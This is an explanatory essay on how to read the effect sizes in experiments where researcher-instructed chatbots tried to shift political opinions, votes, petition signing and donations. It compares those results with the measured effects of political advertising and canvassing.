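# What Small Average Effects in AI Persuasion Experiments Mean

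## How the experiments produce a number

AI persuasion experiments measure how much a conversation with a chatbot changes what people think. The chatbots run on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and researchers instruct them to argue for a particular candidate, policy or belief. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average change is usually between two or three points and a little over ten, though it is larger for some groups of participants.

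Researchers disagree about what such numbers mean. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, wrote that chatbots seem to persuade on a different scale from political advertising. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, concluded that the experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make anyone sit through an argument. Neither side disputes the measurements, and Velez and his colleagues reproduced a large effect with the standard method. Understanding the dispute requires knowing how researchers measure a chat's effect.

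### One experiment, step by step

A participant, usually someone who takes online surveys for a small fee, reads a political statement and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100. One unit on that scale is a scale point. The participant then chats for several minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade them toward one side. The chatbot offers arguments and answers objections. Afterward, the participant rates the same statement again.

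The second rating means little by itself, because people's answers can change between two askings for reasons unrelated to the arguments. They may think harder the second time, or guess what the researchers hope to see. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), some Canadian supporters of the Liberal leader Mark Carney had already put their likelihood of voting at 100 out of 100. Their average fell by 1.2 points after a chat with a pro-Carney chatbot, though the chatbot probably didn't put them off voting. The researchers attributed similar dips in their Polish data to regression to the mean, since people who start at the top of the scale can only move down.

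To separate persuasion from drift, researchers randomly assign participants to either the persuasive chatbot or a comparison condition, often a control conversation on a neutral topic. Velez and colleagues had their comparison group talk to a chatbot about impressions of autumn. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so they should also drift alike. Any difference between their later answers, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the persuasion. This difference, the average treatment effect, is the mean outcome of people assigned to the persuasive conversation minus the mean outcome of those assigned to the comparison condition.

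The choice of comparison changes the number a good deal. Take three invented groups who rate the same statement:

| Group | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argues for the statement | 40 | 52 |
| Control conversation | 40 | 43 |
| Chatbot argues against the statement | 40 | 36 |

The first row alone shows a shift of 12 points. The control group drifted 3 points without hearing any argument, so the average treatment effect against the control conversation is 9. A researcher who has no control group and compares the two persuasive chatbots with each other will report 16, the sum of the 9 points by which one chatbot pushed people up and the 7 by which the other pushed them down.

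Setting two chatbots against each other lets every participant contribute to the measurement of persuasion and produces a larger gap, which is easier to tell from chance. But researchers cannot tell from the gap alone how much each chatbot contributed.

### Scale points, percentage points and standard deviations

Many papers print scale points as "percentage points" or "pp", so they are easy to confuse with actual percentage points, which measure a change in the share of people who give an answer, vote a certain way or do something. Suppose a chatbot moves everyone up by exactly nine scale points. A person at 20 goes to 29 and still disagrees with the statement, while a person at 45 goes to 54 and now agrees. Only those who started just below the midpoint change sides. If they make up seven in every hundred participants, the share who agree rises by seven percentage points.

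Researchers can also express an effect in standard deviations (SDs), which measure how spread out people's answers are, to compare studies that used different scales. A nine-point effect is 0.3 SD if the answers have an SD of 30 points, but 0.6 SD if people mostly agree and the SD is 15.

The result of one experiment can be reported accurately as very different numbers, depending on the units. Velez and colleagues had a chatbot argue openly against participants' existing views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. The average effect was 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. Since there are four steps between 1 and 5, that is about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers treated one of their three questions, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote, the effect was 21 percentage points.

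### Chatbots arguing for candidates

The main evidence on candidates comes from Lin and colleagues, who ran experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, 2,306 people rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). Each then chose what mattered most to their vote from a list of 19 items, which were policy issues for some participants and personal qualities, such as integrity or competence, for others. They explained the choice in their own words, and the researchers put those answers into the chatbot's instructions, along with the candidate it was to promote. The chatbot could search the web before it replied.

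The researchers told participants that the study was about how humans and AI interact and that the AI was neutral. Participants learned only afterwards that the AI had been instructed to persuade them. The conversation ran for three rounds of messages.

The American experiment had no control conversation. Half the participants talked with a pro-Harris chatbot and half with a pro-Trump one. With starting preferences held equal, the pro-Harris group averaged 42.7 afterwards and the pro-Trump group 45.5, a gap of 2.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7). The regression results imply a gap of nearly 4 points when the conversation dealt with policy and about 2 when it dealt with the candidates' personal qualities.

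In Canada the chatbots argued for Carney or for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. With the standard version of the chatbot, the gaps were far wider, at 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. When the researchers told the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, the gap shrank to about 4 points in Canada and about 2 in Poland.

In news coverage of these results, Waldron (2026) wrote in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the chatbots moved opposition voters by 10 points or more in many cases. Such a shift among opponents can equal the gap between two chatbots across all participants. For example, the pro-Carney chatbot might move Poilievre's supporters by ten points and leave Carney's own supporters where they were, while the pro-Poilievre chatbot does the reverse. Within each camp, one chatbot has then moved people by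 ten points and the other by none, so the gap is ten points in both camps and overall. Yet if the camps are the same size, each chatbot has moved the average person who talked to it by only five points.

The same caution applies to the American result. Vargiu and Nai summarised it as an increase of around 2–3 points for whichever candidate the conversation favoured. But the 2.9-point gap combines the effects of two chatbots, one for each candidate, so the average effect of each across all voters is roughly half that. The summary better describes people who initially supported the other candidate. Vargiu and Nai also noted that these people moved more than a candidate's existing supporters.

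A smaller trial by the same team used both kinds of comparison. It concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and the researchers sorted about 500 participants by their initial support for it:

- Strong opponents, who started below 20, talked either with a chatbot that argued for a yes vote or with a control chatbot. The persuasive chatbot left them 14.8 points more favourable than the control did.
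- Strong supporters, who started above 80, talked with a chatbot that argued for a no vote or with a control. The persuasive chatbot lowered their support by 5.6 points.
- Everyone in between talked with a yes chatbot or a no chatbot, and the gap between the two was 22.7 points.

The last figure is the easiest to misread. If the two chatbots were equally effective, each moved people by about 11 points, less than the yes chatbot moved strong opponents. The estimates are also rough. Only 99 strong opponents took part, and the confidence interval for their 14.8-point shift runs from 6.0 to 23.7.

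### Chatbots arguing about issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied issues instead of candidates, on a much larger scale. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political questions. Participants rated their agreement before and after. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers compared participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, so the figures measure how far one chatbot moves people's opinions.

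The best-known commercial models of the time, all now well out of date, had average effects of about 9 to 12 scale points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o had the smallest and largest effects, at 8.6 points for the August 2024 release and 11.8 for the March 2025 release. The effect was 9.1 points for xAI's Grok-3 and 10.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Across the whole set of models, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with about 1.6 additional points.

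The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o was larger than that, although the researchers assumed both versions were the same size. They attributed the difference to post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text. To test post-training directly, they built a second model that predicted which of at least a dozen candidate replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that reply. On open-source models, this added 2.3 points to a starting effect of 7.3.

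Instructions mattered about as much. A chatbot told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual, a prominent public worry about AI persuasion, added less than half a point.

In one part of the experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some participants a 200-word persuasive message written by a model instead of a conversation. The message from GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points and the one from GPT-4.5 by 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved participants by about 3 and 3.6 points more. A message that takes about a minute to read therefore produced roughly two-thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation.

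The researchers also estimated the effect of combining every technique that helped. According to Vargiu and Nai, the estimate was 16 points on average, and 26 among people who initially disagreed. The same settings made the chatbot's claims less accurate.

### Other estimates

Not every study has found that conversation helps. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared generic messages from a language model with tailored messages and interactive exchanges on controversial issues in the United States, and found all of them about equally persuasive. This conflicts with the British result less than it seems to, because an advantage of three points is hard to detect in a small sample. If answers have an SD of 30 points, a researcher needs about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The paper's conclusion, "not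 clearly more persuasive", does not rule out an advantage of that size.

Pooled estimates also need care because their comparison groups differ. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared language models with human persuaders. An average of zero in such an analysis would mean that the two persuade equally well, not that the models fail to persuade. Among pooled comparisons with no persuasion, the highest figure comes from work on conspiracy theories. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction in belief of 0.45 SD over nine trials of AI dialogues, somewhat more than the 0.36 SD they measured themselves for basic income.

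### Why some results are low and others high

The table below sets the main results side by side, each with its comparison.

| Experiment | Who took part | Comparison | Effect (scale points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US candidates | All participants | Opposing chatbots | 2.9 |
| Same, Canadian candidates | All participants | Opposing chatbots | 10.0 |
| Same, Polish candidates | All participants | Opposing chatbots | 9.9 |
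| Same, Massachusetts measure | People without strong views | Opposing chatbots | 22.7 |
| Same, Massachusetts measure | Strong opponents | Control chatbot | 14.8 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, UK issues | All participants | No persuasive conversation | 8.6 to 11.8, by model |
| Velez and colleagues, basic income | Nearly all argued against their own view | Control conversation | About 12 (converted from a five-point scale) |

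Some of the spread disappears once the comparisons match. If opposing chatbots contribute equally, halving the gap between them gives the movement per chatbot, which is about 1.4 points for the American candidates, 5 for the Canadian and Polish ones, and 11 for the Massachusetts measure. This puts the Massachusetts figure within the British range for issues, but the American presidential result falls further below everything else.

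Familiarity is the most plausible reason. By the autumn of 2024 Trump was on his third presidential campaign, and nearly all American voters must already have had an opinion of him. Lin and colleagues' data fit this explanation. In the American experiment, people's answers before the chat, together with the version of the chat they received, accounted for 94% of the variation in their answers afterwards, compared with 79% in Canada and Poland. Carney had led his party for only weeks when Canada voted, and Nawrocki had never held elected office. The psychedelics measure was newer still to most people, and PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes it as less polarised along party lines. Similarly, Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected that people would not yet have settled views on it. However, none of these teams assigned familiarity at random, and the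 experiments also differ in country, chatbot and length of conversation, so the explanation rests on a pattern across a handful of cases.

The size of the effect also depends heavily on which participants are included in the average. Someone who already rates a candidate at 95 out of 100 can move up only five points, and an average over opponents excludes the many people like this. For the most persuasive combination of techniques in the British experiment, the estimate is 16 points across all participants and 26 among opponents. In the basic income experiment, the chatbot argued against each participant's initial position, except for those who started out neutral, so the result resembles an average over opponents even though it covers the whole sample.

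A simple before-and-after comparison can also mislead about opponents, because people who give an extreme first answer tend to give a milder one the second time, whether or not anything persuaded them. The 14.8-point effect among strong opponents in Massachusetts avoids this problem because the control group started out just as opposed.

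## What a few points mean for votes and actions

The number of votes changed by a shift of, say, three points on a 0–100 scale depends on how many people were near the dividing line between the two choices beforehand, because only people who cross that line change sides.

### How many people cross the line

Suppose everyone above 50 votes for a measure, everyone below 50 votes against it, and a chat moves each person up by three points. Only people who started between 47 and 50 change sides. For a small, uniform shift, the share of people who change sides is roughly the size of the shift times the share of people per scale point near 50. The table applies this rule to three invented electorates.

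| Electorate | Where people start | Share of people per scale point near 50 | Share who cross after a 3-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Spread evenly from 0 to 100 | 1% | 3 percentage points |
| Polarised | 80% at the extremes, 20% spread evenly from 10 to 90 | 0.25% | 0.75 percentage points |
| Undecided | Half packed evenly between 45 and 55 | 5% | 15 percentage points |

The same shift changes twenty times as many votes in the undecided electorate as in the polarised one.

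The rule breaks down for larger shifts because the crowding near 50 stops at 45. A ten-point shift in the undecided electorate would move about 28% of people across the line, assuming that the other half of the electorate is spread evenly over the rest of the scale. If the crowding continued down to 40, the figure would be 50%.

Real shifts are not uniform either, and people far from the line can move without changing their votes. Suppose that in the polarised electorate, the 40% of people at the bottom of the scale each move up by 7.5 points and nobody else moves. The average shift is again three points, but no votes change.

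The dividing line also isn't always at 50. On Lin and colleagues' scale from Harris to Trump, someone at 50 might like both candidates equally, dislike both equally or have no interest in either. These people would probably behave differently on election day.

### The argument in peer review

In the peer review file that *Nature* published for Lin and colleagues' *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), one anonymous referee accepted that the chatbots had an effect but doubted that two or three points on a 0–100 scale would matter in practice. The referee wrote that calling such a shift a meaningful influence on elections "could be an overreach", particularly in a national race full of competing messages.

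Another referee noted that a person who moves from 100 to 98 on the scale would still vote the same way, and asked for an analysis of the people who had crossed 50.

The researchers agreed about the extremes and pointed to a different measure. They had asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day, and the options included a third party and not voting. In the United States, stated votes moved by about 2 percentage points toward the chatbot's candidate. In Canada and Poland, they moved by about 10 percentage points among people who had not initially supported that candidate. Both referees eventually said they were satisfied.

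The reply did not include a count of people who crossed 50. A later British study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), did count people who changed sides, on policies instead of candidates. After talking with a chatbot, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it. The average effect of those chats was about 14 scale points. Human persuaders won over 24–34% of opponents. Because the researchers compared the 48% with that result, the comparison doesn't show how many people would have changed sides without any persuasion.

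In their supplementary material, Lin and colleagues reported effects on both the preference scale and stated votes. The table below shows the gaps between people who talked with opposing chatbots, and its last column divides the gap in votes by the gap on the scale.

| Stated vote | Gap on the 0–100 scale | Gap in stated votes (percentage points) | Percentage points per scale point |
|---|---|---|---|
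| US, for Harris | 2.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| US, for Trump | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Canada, for Carney | 10.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| Canada, for Poilievre | 10.0 | 9.8 | 1.0 |
| Poland, first round, for Trzaskowski | 9.9 | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| Poland, first round, for Nawrocki | 9.9 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Poland, runoff, for Trzaskowski | 9.9 | 11.4 | 1.1 |
| Poland, runoff, for Nawrocki | 9.9 | 13.3 | 1.3 |

In these elections, each scale point corresponded to roughly one percentage point of stated votes. The Polish rows show how much the wording of the question matters. In the first round, a person could come to prefer Nawrocki to Trzaskowski and still vote for someone else. The runoff question offered only those two, and Nawrocki's gain was twice as large.

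The American conversion from points to votes is surprisingly high. The published regression results imply that people's initial preferences had an SD of about 42 points. That is closer to the 50 expected if half the electorate were at 0 and half at 100 than to the 29 expected if preferences were evenly spread. With preferences this polarised, a uniform shift of 2.9 points should have changed well under 2.9% of votes.

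Part of the explanation is probably that people can change their stated vote without crossing 50. A lukewarm Harris supporter who had planned to stay at home may decide to vote after a chat with the pro-Harris chatbot. Lin and colleagues found signs of this. The chatbots changed preferences mostly among the other side's supporters, but raised the stated likelihood of voting among their own candidate's supporters. People near the middle may also have moved further than average.

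People who only moved from 100 to 98 would have given the same answer to the vote question as before, so small shifts at the ends of the scale can't explain changes in stated votes. Stated votes are much weaker evidence about real elections, because participants answered a hypothetical question minutes after a conversation in which they had heard one side. To avoid influencing real votes, the researchers told participants about the persuasion before election day, so nobody can check the answers against what people did. The American analysis of stated votes was also exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it in advance.

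The 10-percentage-point figure should also be discounted somewhat, because it covers only people who did not initially support the candidate. Their answers could only stay the same or move toward that candidate, and some would have answered differently the second time anyway. Across all Canadian participants who talked with the standard chatbots, stated votes for the promoted candidate rose by 5.0 percentage points after the pro-Carney chat and 7.2 after the pro-Poilievre one.

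### One effect in three units

The conversion can also be well above one for one. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the basic income chat had an effect of 0.36 SD, which was equivalent to 0.49 points on a five-point scale or 21 percentage points in a yes-or-no vote. The same effect might seem modest when reported only in standard deviations and enormous when reported only in votes.

The first two figures are the same measurement in different units, and both come from an average of three questions. Dividing 0.49 by 0.36 gives the standard deviation of people's answers, about 1.4 points on the five-point scale.

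The 21 percentage points come only from the question about $1,500 a month. The researchers counted support as a vote for the payment and counted both neutral answers and opposition as votes against it, so a small shift between neutral and mild support, in either direction, changes how a person's vote is counted. A mild supporter who becomes neutral, for example, counts as a lost yes vote, even though that person doesn't oppose the payment and might not vote at all in a real referendum.

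A rough calculation shows how a shift of 0.49 points can produce a change of 21 percentage points. Suppose answers to the payment question moved as much as the three-question average, and everyone who moved went one step in the direction of the argument. Then 49 people in every 100 moved one step, and 21 of them crossed the line by doing so. Since 0.49 points is about 12 points on a 0–100 scale, each point on that scale corresponds to about 1.7 percentage points.

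Counting votes also discards information, because it leaves out every shift in opinion that doesn't change a vote. The same study included a much weaker treatment, in which a chatbot slipped arguments into ordinary conversations. Its effect on the three-question average was 0.034 SD, just large enough to distinguish from zero. Measured in votes, the effect was 1 percentage point, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so a researcher who had measured only votes could not have told whether the treatment did anything.

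### "Small", "medium" and "large"

Psychologists often call an effect of 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, following the statistician Jacob Cohen. He offered these labels as a fallback for researchers who had no better basis for judging size in their own field. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 SD puts the average person who talked with the persuasive chatbot above about 64% of the comparison group.

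By these labels, the basic income chat had an effect between small and medium, yet a swing of 21 percentage points would overturn most referendums. The American presidential gap of 2.9 points was only about 0.07 SD, far below "small", because Americans' preferences varied so widely. Stated votes still differed by two to three percentage points, and a smaller margin can decide a state in a presidential election.

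A better approach is to choose in advance the smallest effect that would change a decision, such as whether a campaign should pay for a chatbot or whether a regulator should act. This threshold is called the smallest effect size of interest. Researchers then compare the whole confidence interval with it. The effect is big enough to matter if the interval lies above the threshold and too small if the interval lies below it, even if the effect clearly differs from zero.

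The gap in stated votes for Harris shows how much depends on the threshold. The estimate was 3.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 1.8 to 4.4:

- With a threshold of 1 percentage point, the effect matters.
- With a threshold of 5, it doesn't.
- With a threshold of 3, the experiment was too small to tell.

In the peer review, the doubtful referee and the authors disagreed about whether the effect was meaningful, but neither said how large an effect would have to be to qualify. The referee asked for the size of the effect after a correction for multiple comparisons, which guards against false positives when researchers test many outcomes. The authors correctly replied that such corrections change how strong the evidence must be but leave the estimated effect the same. No statistical correction could have settled whether the effect was meaningful.

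A threshold also has to apply to the right population. A change of two percentage points among people who chat with a persuasive bot is a much smaller change across the electorate if few voters chat with one.

### The persuasion rate

Economists have their own way of putting persuasion on a common scale. The persuasion rate is the percentage of people who change their behaviour, out of those who receive a message and were not already going to do what it urges. In a survey of the field, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, gave the formula as:

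f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups who take the action, such as voting. The shares who receive the message are e_T and e_C, and y_0 is the share who would act without any message. Researchers usually can't observe y_0, so they use y_C instead.

The formula follows from a simple model in which people receive the message at random and it persuades the same fraction of unpersuaded people everywhere. The share of a group who act is then y_0 plus the product of the share who receive the message, the persuasion rate (as a fraction) and the share left to persuade. Subtracting the control group's share from the treatment group's and rearranging gives the formula.

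DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point. Suppose that only 10% of the treatment group receive it, and that 80% of people would have voted anyway. Then only 2% of the treatment group both receive the mailing and would not have voted without it. Half of them vote because of it, so the persuasion rate is 50%.

They also calculated persuasion rates for real campaigns to raise turnout. In the 1920s, Harold Gosnell sent people a card reminding them to register to vote, and 42% of those who got the card registered, compared with 33% of those who did not get it. Dividing the nine-point difference by the 67% who would not otherwise have registered gives a rate of 13.4%. In New Haven in 1998, door-to-door canvassing raised turnout by 2.4 percentage points, from 44.8% to 47.2%. But canvassers reached 27% of the households on their list, so the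 rate was 15.6%, higher than for Gosnell's card.

The persuasion rate can rank two results differently from the gap in stated votes. In Canada, the pro-Poilievre chatbot produced the larger gap, 9.8 percentage points against 8.4 for the pro-Carney chatbot. But Carney already had more support, so his chatbot had fewer people left to win over. About 45% of those who talked with the pro-Poilievre chatbot said they would vote for Carney, while 26% of those who talked with the pro-Carney chatbot said they would vote for Poilievre. The persuasion rate is therefore about 15% for the pro-Carney chatbot and 13% for the pro-Poilievre one. The American rates are about 6% for Harris and 4% for Trump. All four rates are somewhat too high, because the comparison group had heard the other side's case instead of no case.

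*Identifying the effect of persuasion* (2023) proves that the usual formula for this measure does not, in general, give the true rate of persuasion for any particular group of people. One reason is that when a message reaches only some of its targets, the formula can combine the effect among the people it reached with the share left to persuade among everyone. People who open the door to a canvasser, for example, may be easier or harder to persuade than people who don't.

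Chatbot experiments largely avoid this problem because nearly everyone assigned to chat does so. But the formula also assumes that the message drives nobody away. If a chatbot wins over ten people and drives away four, the formula gives the number persuaded as six.

A message with a high persuasion rate can also add very few votes. The mailing in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's example persuaded half of the people it could have persuaded but raised turnout by only one percentage point. The rate is useful for comparing how well two messages work on the people they reach, but predicting an election requires the change in votes.

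### People with no room to move

Researchers call the lack of room near the end of a scale a ceiling effect, and it pulls averages down. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, the median participant already rated their likelihood of voting at 100. The chatbots had little effect on these people and a noticeable one on those below 100:

| Supporters of | Started below 100 | Started at 100 |
|---|---|---|
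| Harris | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Trump | 4.0 | 0.8 |

*Difference in stated likelihood of voting, in scale points, between people who talked with their own candidate's chatbot and people who talked with the opponent's.*

Averaged over everyone, the differences were just over two points for each candidate's supporters. That average understates how much a chatbot can affect people who aren't already certain to vote. It is a more reasonable guide to the effect on votes, because a chatbot can't gain additional votes from people who are already certain to vote.

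Vargiu and Nai, who had also refereed the paper and signed their reports, suggested an analysis excluding participants who already favoured a candidate as strongly as the scale allowed before talking with that candidate's chatbot. Excluding them would raise the average effect, but that average would apply to a smaller group of people.

### People who answer to please

A more serious worry is that participants may not have changed their minds. Someone who has spent ten minutes with a chatbot that praises a policy can guess what the researchers are testing and may report more support for the policy to please them. Psychologists call this a demand effect. A control conversation does not remove it, because people who chatted about an unrelated topic, such as autumn, have no reason to report more support.

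Participants can notice the persuasion. People in Velez and colleagues' experiment rated the openly persuasive chatbot 1.55 SD higher than the control chatbot on whether it was trying to persuade them. In a summary of Lin and colleagues' paper, Nature Asia (2025) stated that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them and that the effects might not carry over to real politics. The claim about what participants knew does not match the American experiment, where the researchers described the AI as neutral until the study was over, though many participants may have worked out for themselves that it was trying to persuade them.

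Several findings suggest that demand effects can't fully explain the results. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the chatbots still argued for their candidates, but the effect fell by more than half. Participants who only wanted to please the researchers should have changed their answers about as much with or without the facts, although the study's purpose may have been harder to guess when the chatbot was vaguer.

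Lasting effects are further evidence that some participants changed their minds. In the study that compared chatbots with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues could still detect an effect five to ten months later, which they considered hard to explain if people were just saying what researchers wanted to hear. But most of the effect had gone by then. What remained was probably real persuasion, but the rest could have been either persuasion that wore off or politeness.

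### Signing a petition

Researchers can make it harder for people to agree just out of politeness by asking them to do something. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) did this in two experiments with 14,779 British adults, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Each participant was assigned one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, the treatment of pigs and the voting system. A chatbot then tried to persuade them to sign it, in a conversation that lasted about seven minutes on average. The control group chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling.

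To sign the petition, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive messages from the organisation behind it, and click a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. The persuasive chat raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026, which used newer models and different persuasion techniques.

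Attitudes moved much less than signatures did. In the March experiment, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 SD, which is below Cohen's threshold for a "small" effect. From that figure alone, a reader would not have expected signatures to rise by nearly 20 percentage points.

The researchers then checked whether the chats that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures, and found no sign that they did. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the September experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight persuasion techniques in the March experiment, it was 0.18.

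These correlations are weak evidence by themselves because they rest on so few points. With 15 combinations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight techniques, from about −0.6 to 0.8. The correlations also compare types of chat, not people, so they don't show that the people who signed didn't change their opinions.

The results for particular techniques are more convincing. In the September experiment, chatbots told to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, against 0.07 for chatbots with randomly chosen instructions. The two kinds of chat did almost equally well on signatures, at 12 and 13 percentage points. In the March experiment, facts about the issue were again among the best ways to change attitudes and were the worst of the eight techniques for getting signatures:

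| Technique in the March 2026 experiment | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Free choice among all the techniques | 23.7 |
| Helping people plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Leading people through a series of growing commitments | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Even the worst technique worked well, and the best did only 7.5 percentage points better. Effects on support for the petition varied far more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

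The most likely explanation is that the chats persuaded some people and prompted others to act. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who did. Someone who already agrees strongly with a petition has little room to move on a seven-point scale but may not have signed it, and a chatbot can prompt them to do so. The researchers checked whether ceiling effects alone could produce this pattern and concluded that they could not.

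A small shift in attitudes therefore does not rule out a large effect on behaviour. A technique that shifts attitudes a lot may also be a poor way to get people to act. Much of the earlier research ranked chatbots and techniques by their effects on attitudes, and those rankings may not apply to behaviour.

Signing a petition is still very different from voting. Participants could sign immediately after the chat, on the same screen, in perhaps a minute. A voter has to act days or weeks later, with no chatbot present and after hearing from the other side. The chatbots also had instructions to get signatures, so it isn't surprising that they were better at that than at changing opinions. Some participants may also have signed to please the researchers, although giving a real name and email address makes that less likely.

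The September experiment had mixed results for other actions. Participants could give part of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition, and the persuasive chat raised donations by 4.9% of the bonus, or about 8 pence. They could also earn money for the organisation by clicking a button up to 100 times. The chat added 2.3 clicks, but this effect depended heavily on a petition about child poverty and was not statistically significant without it.

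### Giving money away

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested donations more thoroughly in the study that compared chatbots with expert humans. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Participants chatted by text with a canvasser, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, or with a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. Afterwards, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers instructed Claude to explain concretely what a donation achieves, an approach that had worked well in the petition research.

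Compared with the control conversation, the chatbot raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus (confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers by 6.6% (1.5 to 11.6). Relative to its size, the canvassers' effect is much less certain.

These figures measure the amount donated, although the researchers reported them as percentage points. An increase of 21.3 means that the average participant gave about 21 pence more, not that 21 more people in every hundred donated. The chatbot raised 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers did, but the share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher with the chatbot. Much of its advantage came from larger gifts.

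Because participants gave away real money, the result is harder to dismiss as politeness, though giving up part of an unexpected £1 costs little. The canvassers were working by text, though much of their experience was in talking to people. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus and could no longer detect an effect of either the chatbot or the canvassers on how much people gave.

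## Comparing chatbots with advertising and canvassing

Political campaigns spend heavily on persuading voters through advertisements, letters, phone calls and home visits. Whether a chatbot's effect counts as large depends partly on how well these older methods work. Researchers have measured their effects in two kinds of experiment. In survey experiments, researchers pay people to watch an advertisement and question them immediately afterwards. In field experiments, a real campaign contacts randomly chosen voters, and researchers compare them with voters it did not contact.

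The effects of advertising and canvassing are small in surveys and close to zero in most field experiments on general elections. Nearly all the chatbot results come from paid surveys, so the survey results are the fairer comparison. The field results show how much an effect can shrink outside a survey.

### Advertisements in surveys

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential race on 34,000 people (*The small effects of political advertising are small*, 2020). In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, the polling company YouGov recruited a new sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans. Some watched one or two of that week's campaign advertisements, and the rest watched a car insurance advertisement. Everyone then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they would vote.

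Across 59 experimental comparisons, the average advertisement moved ratings of its target by 0.049 points in the intended direction, equivalent to about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Stated votes moved by 0.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from roughly −0.7 to 2.1, so the true effect on votes could have been zero.

Estimates from single experiments were much more extreme, ranging from nearly half a point in the wrong direction to more than half a point in the right one. Samples of 1,000 people produce variation this large by chance. Coppock and colleagues pointed out that if journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen a handful of large effects, most of them in the wrong direction, and might have invented theories to explain them.

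*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) avoided that problem by analysing a complete archive. Swayable, a company that tests advertisements for campaigns, provided every experiment its political clients had run in 2018 and 2020. The archive holds 146 experiments on 617 advertisements, with over 500,000 respondents. The clients were Democratic or left-leaning, and some experiments have incomplete records of who dropped out of the surveys.

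| Elections | Average effect on stated vote (percentage points) | Typical spread between advertisements (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, Congress and other offices | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 2020, offices below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidency | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The presidential figure is almost the same as the one from 2016, although different researchers collected the data in different ways. Advertisements worked better in the lower-profile races, where voters usually know less about the candidates. Chatbots also worked better with less familiar candidates and issues.

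In 2018, the average advertisement moved stated votes by 2.3 percentage points, while one that was one standard deviation better moved them by 3.8. Campaigns run these experiments to find the better advertisements before buying airtime, so a chatbot that is more persuasive than the average advertisement may still be less persuasive than those a well-funded campaign would choose to show.

### Campaign contact in real elections

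Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones, which they ran in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a national door-to-door canvassing operation. The new experiments increased the statistical evidence on personal contact about tenfold. In both sets, campaign contact had an average effect of zero on which candidate people supported in a general election.

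The evidence for this conclusion is strongest for letters, phone calls and canvassing. Kalla and Broockman's best guess for television and online advertising was also zero, but it was based on fewer experiments.

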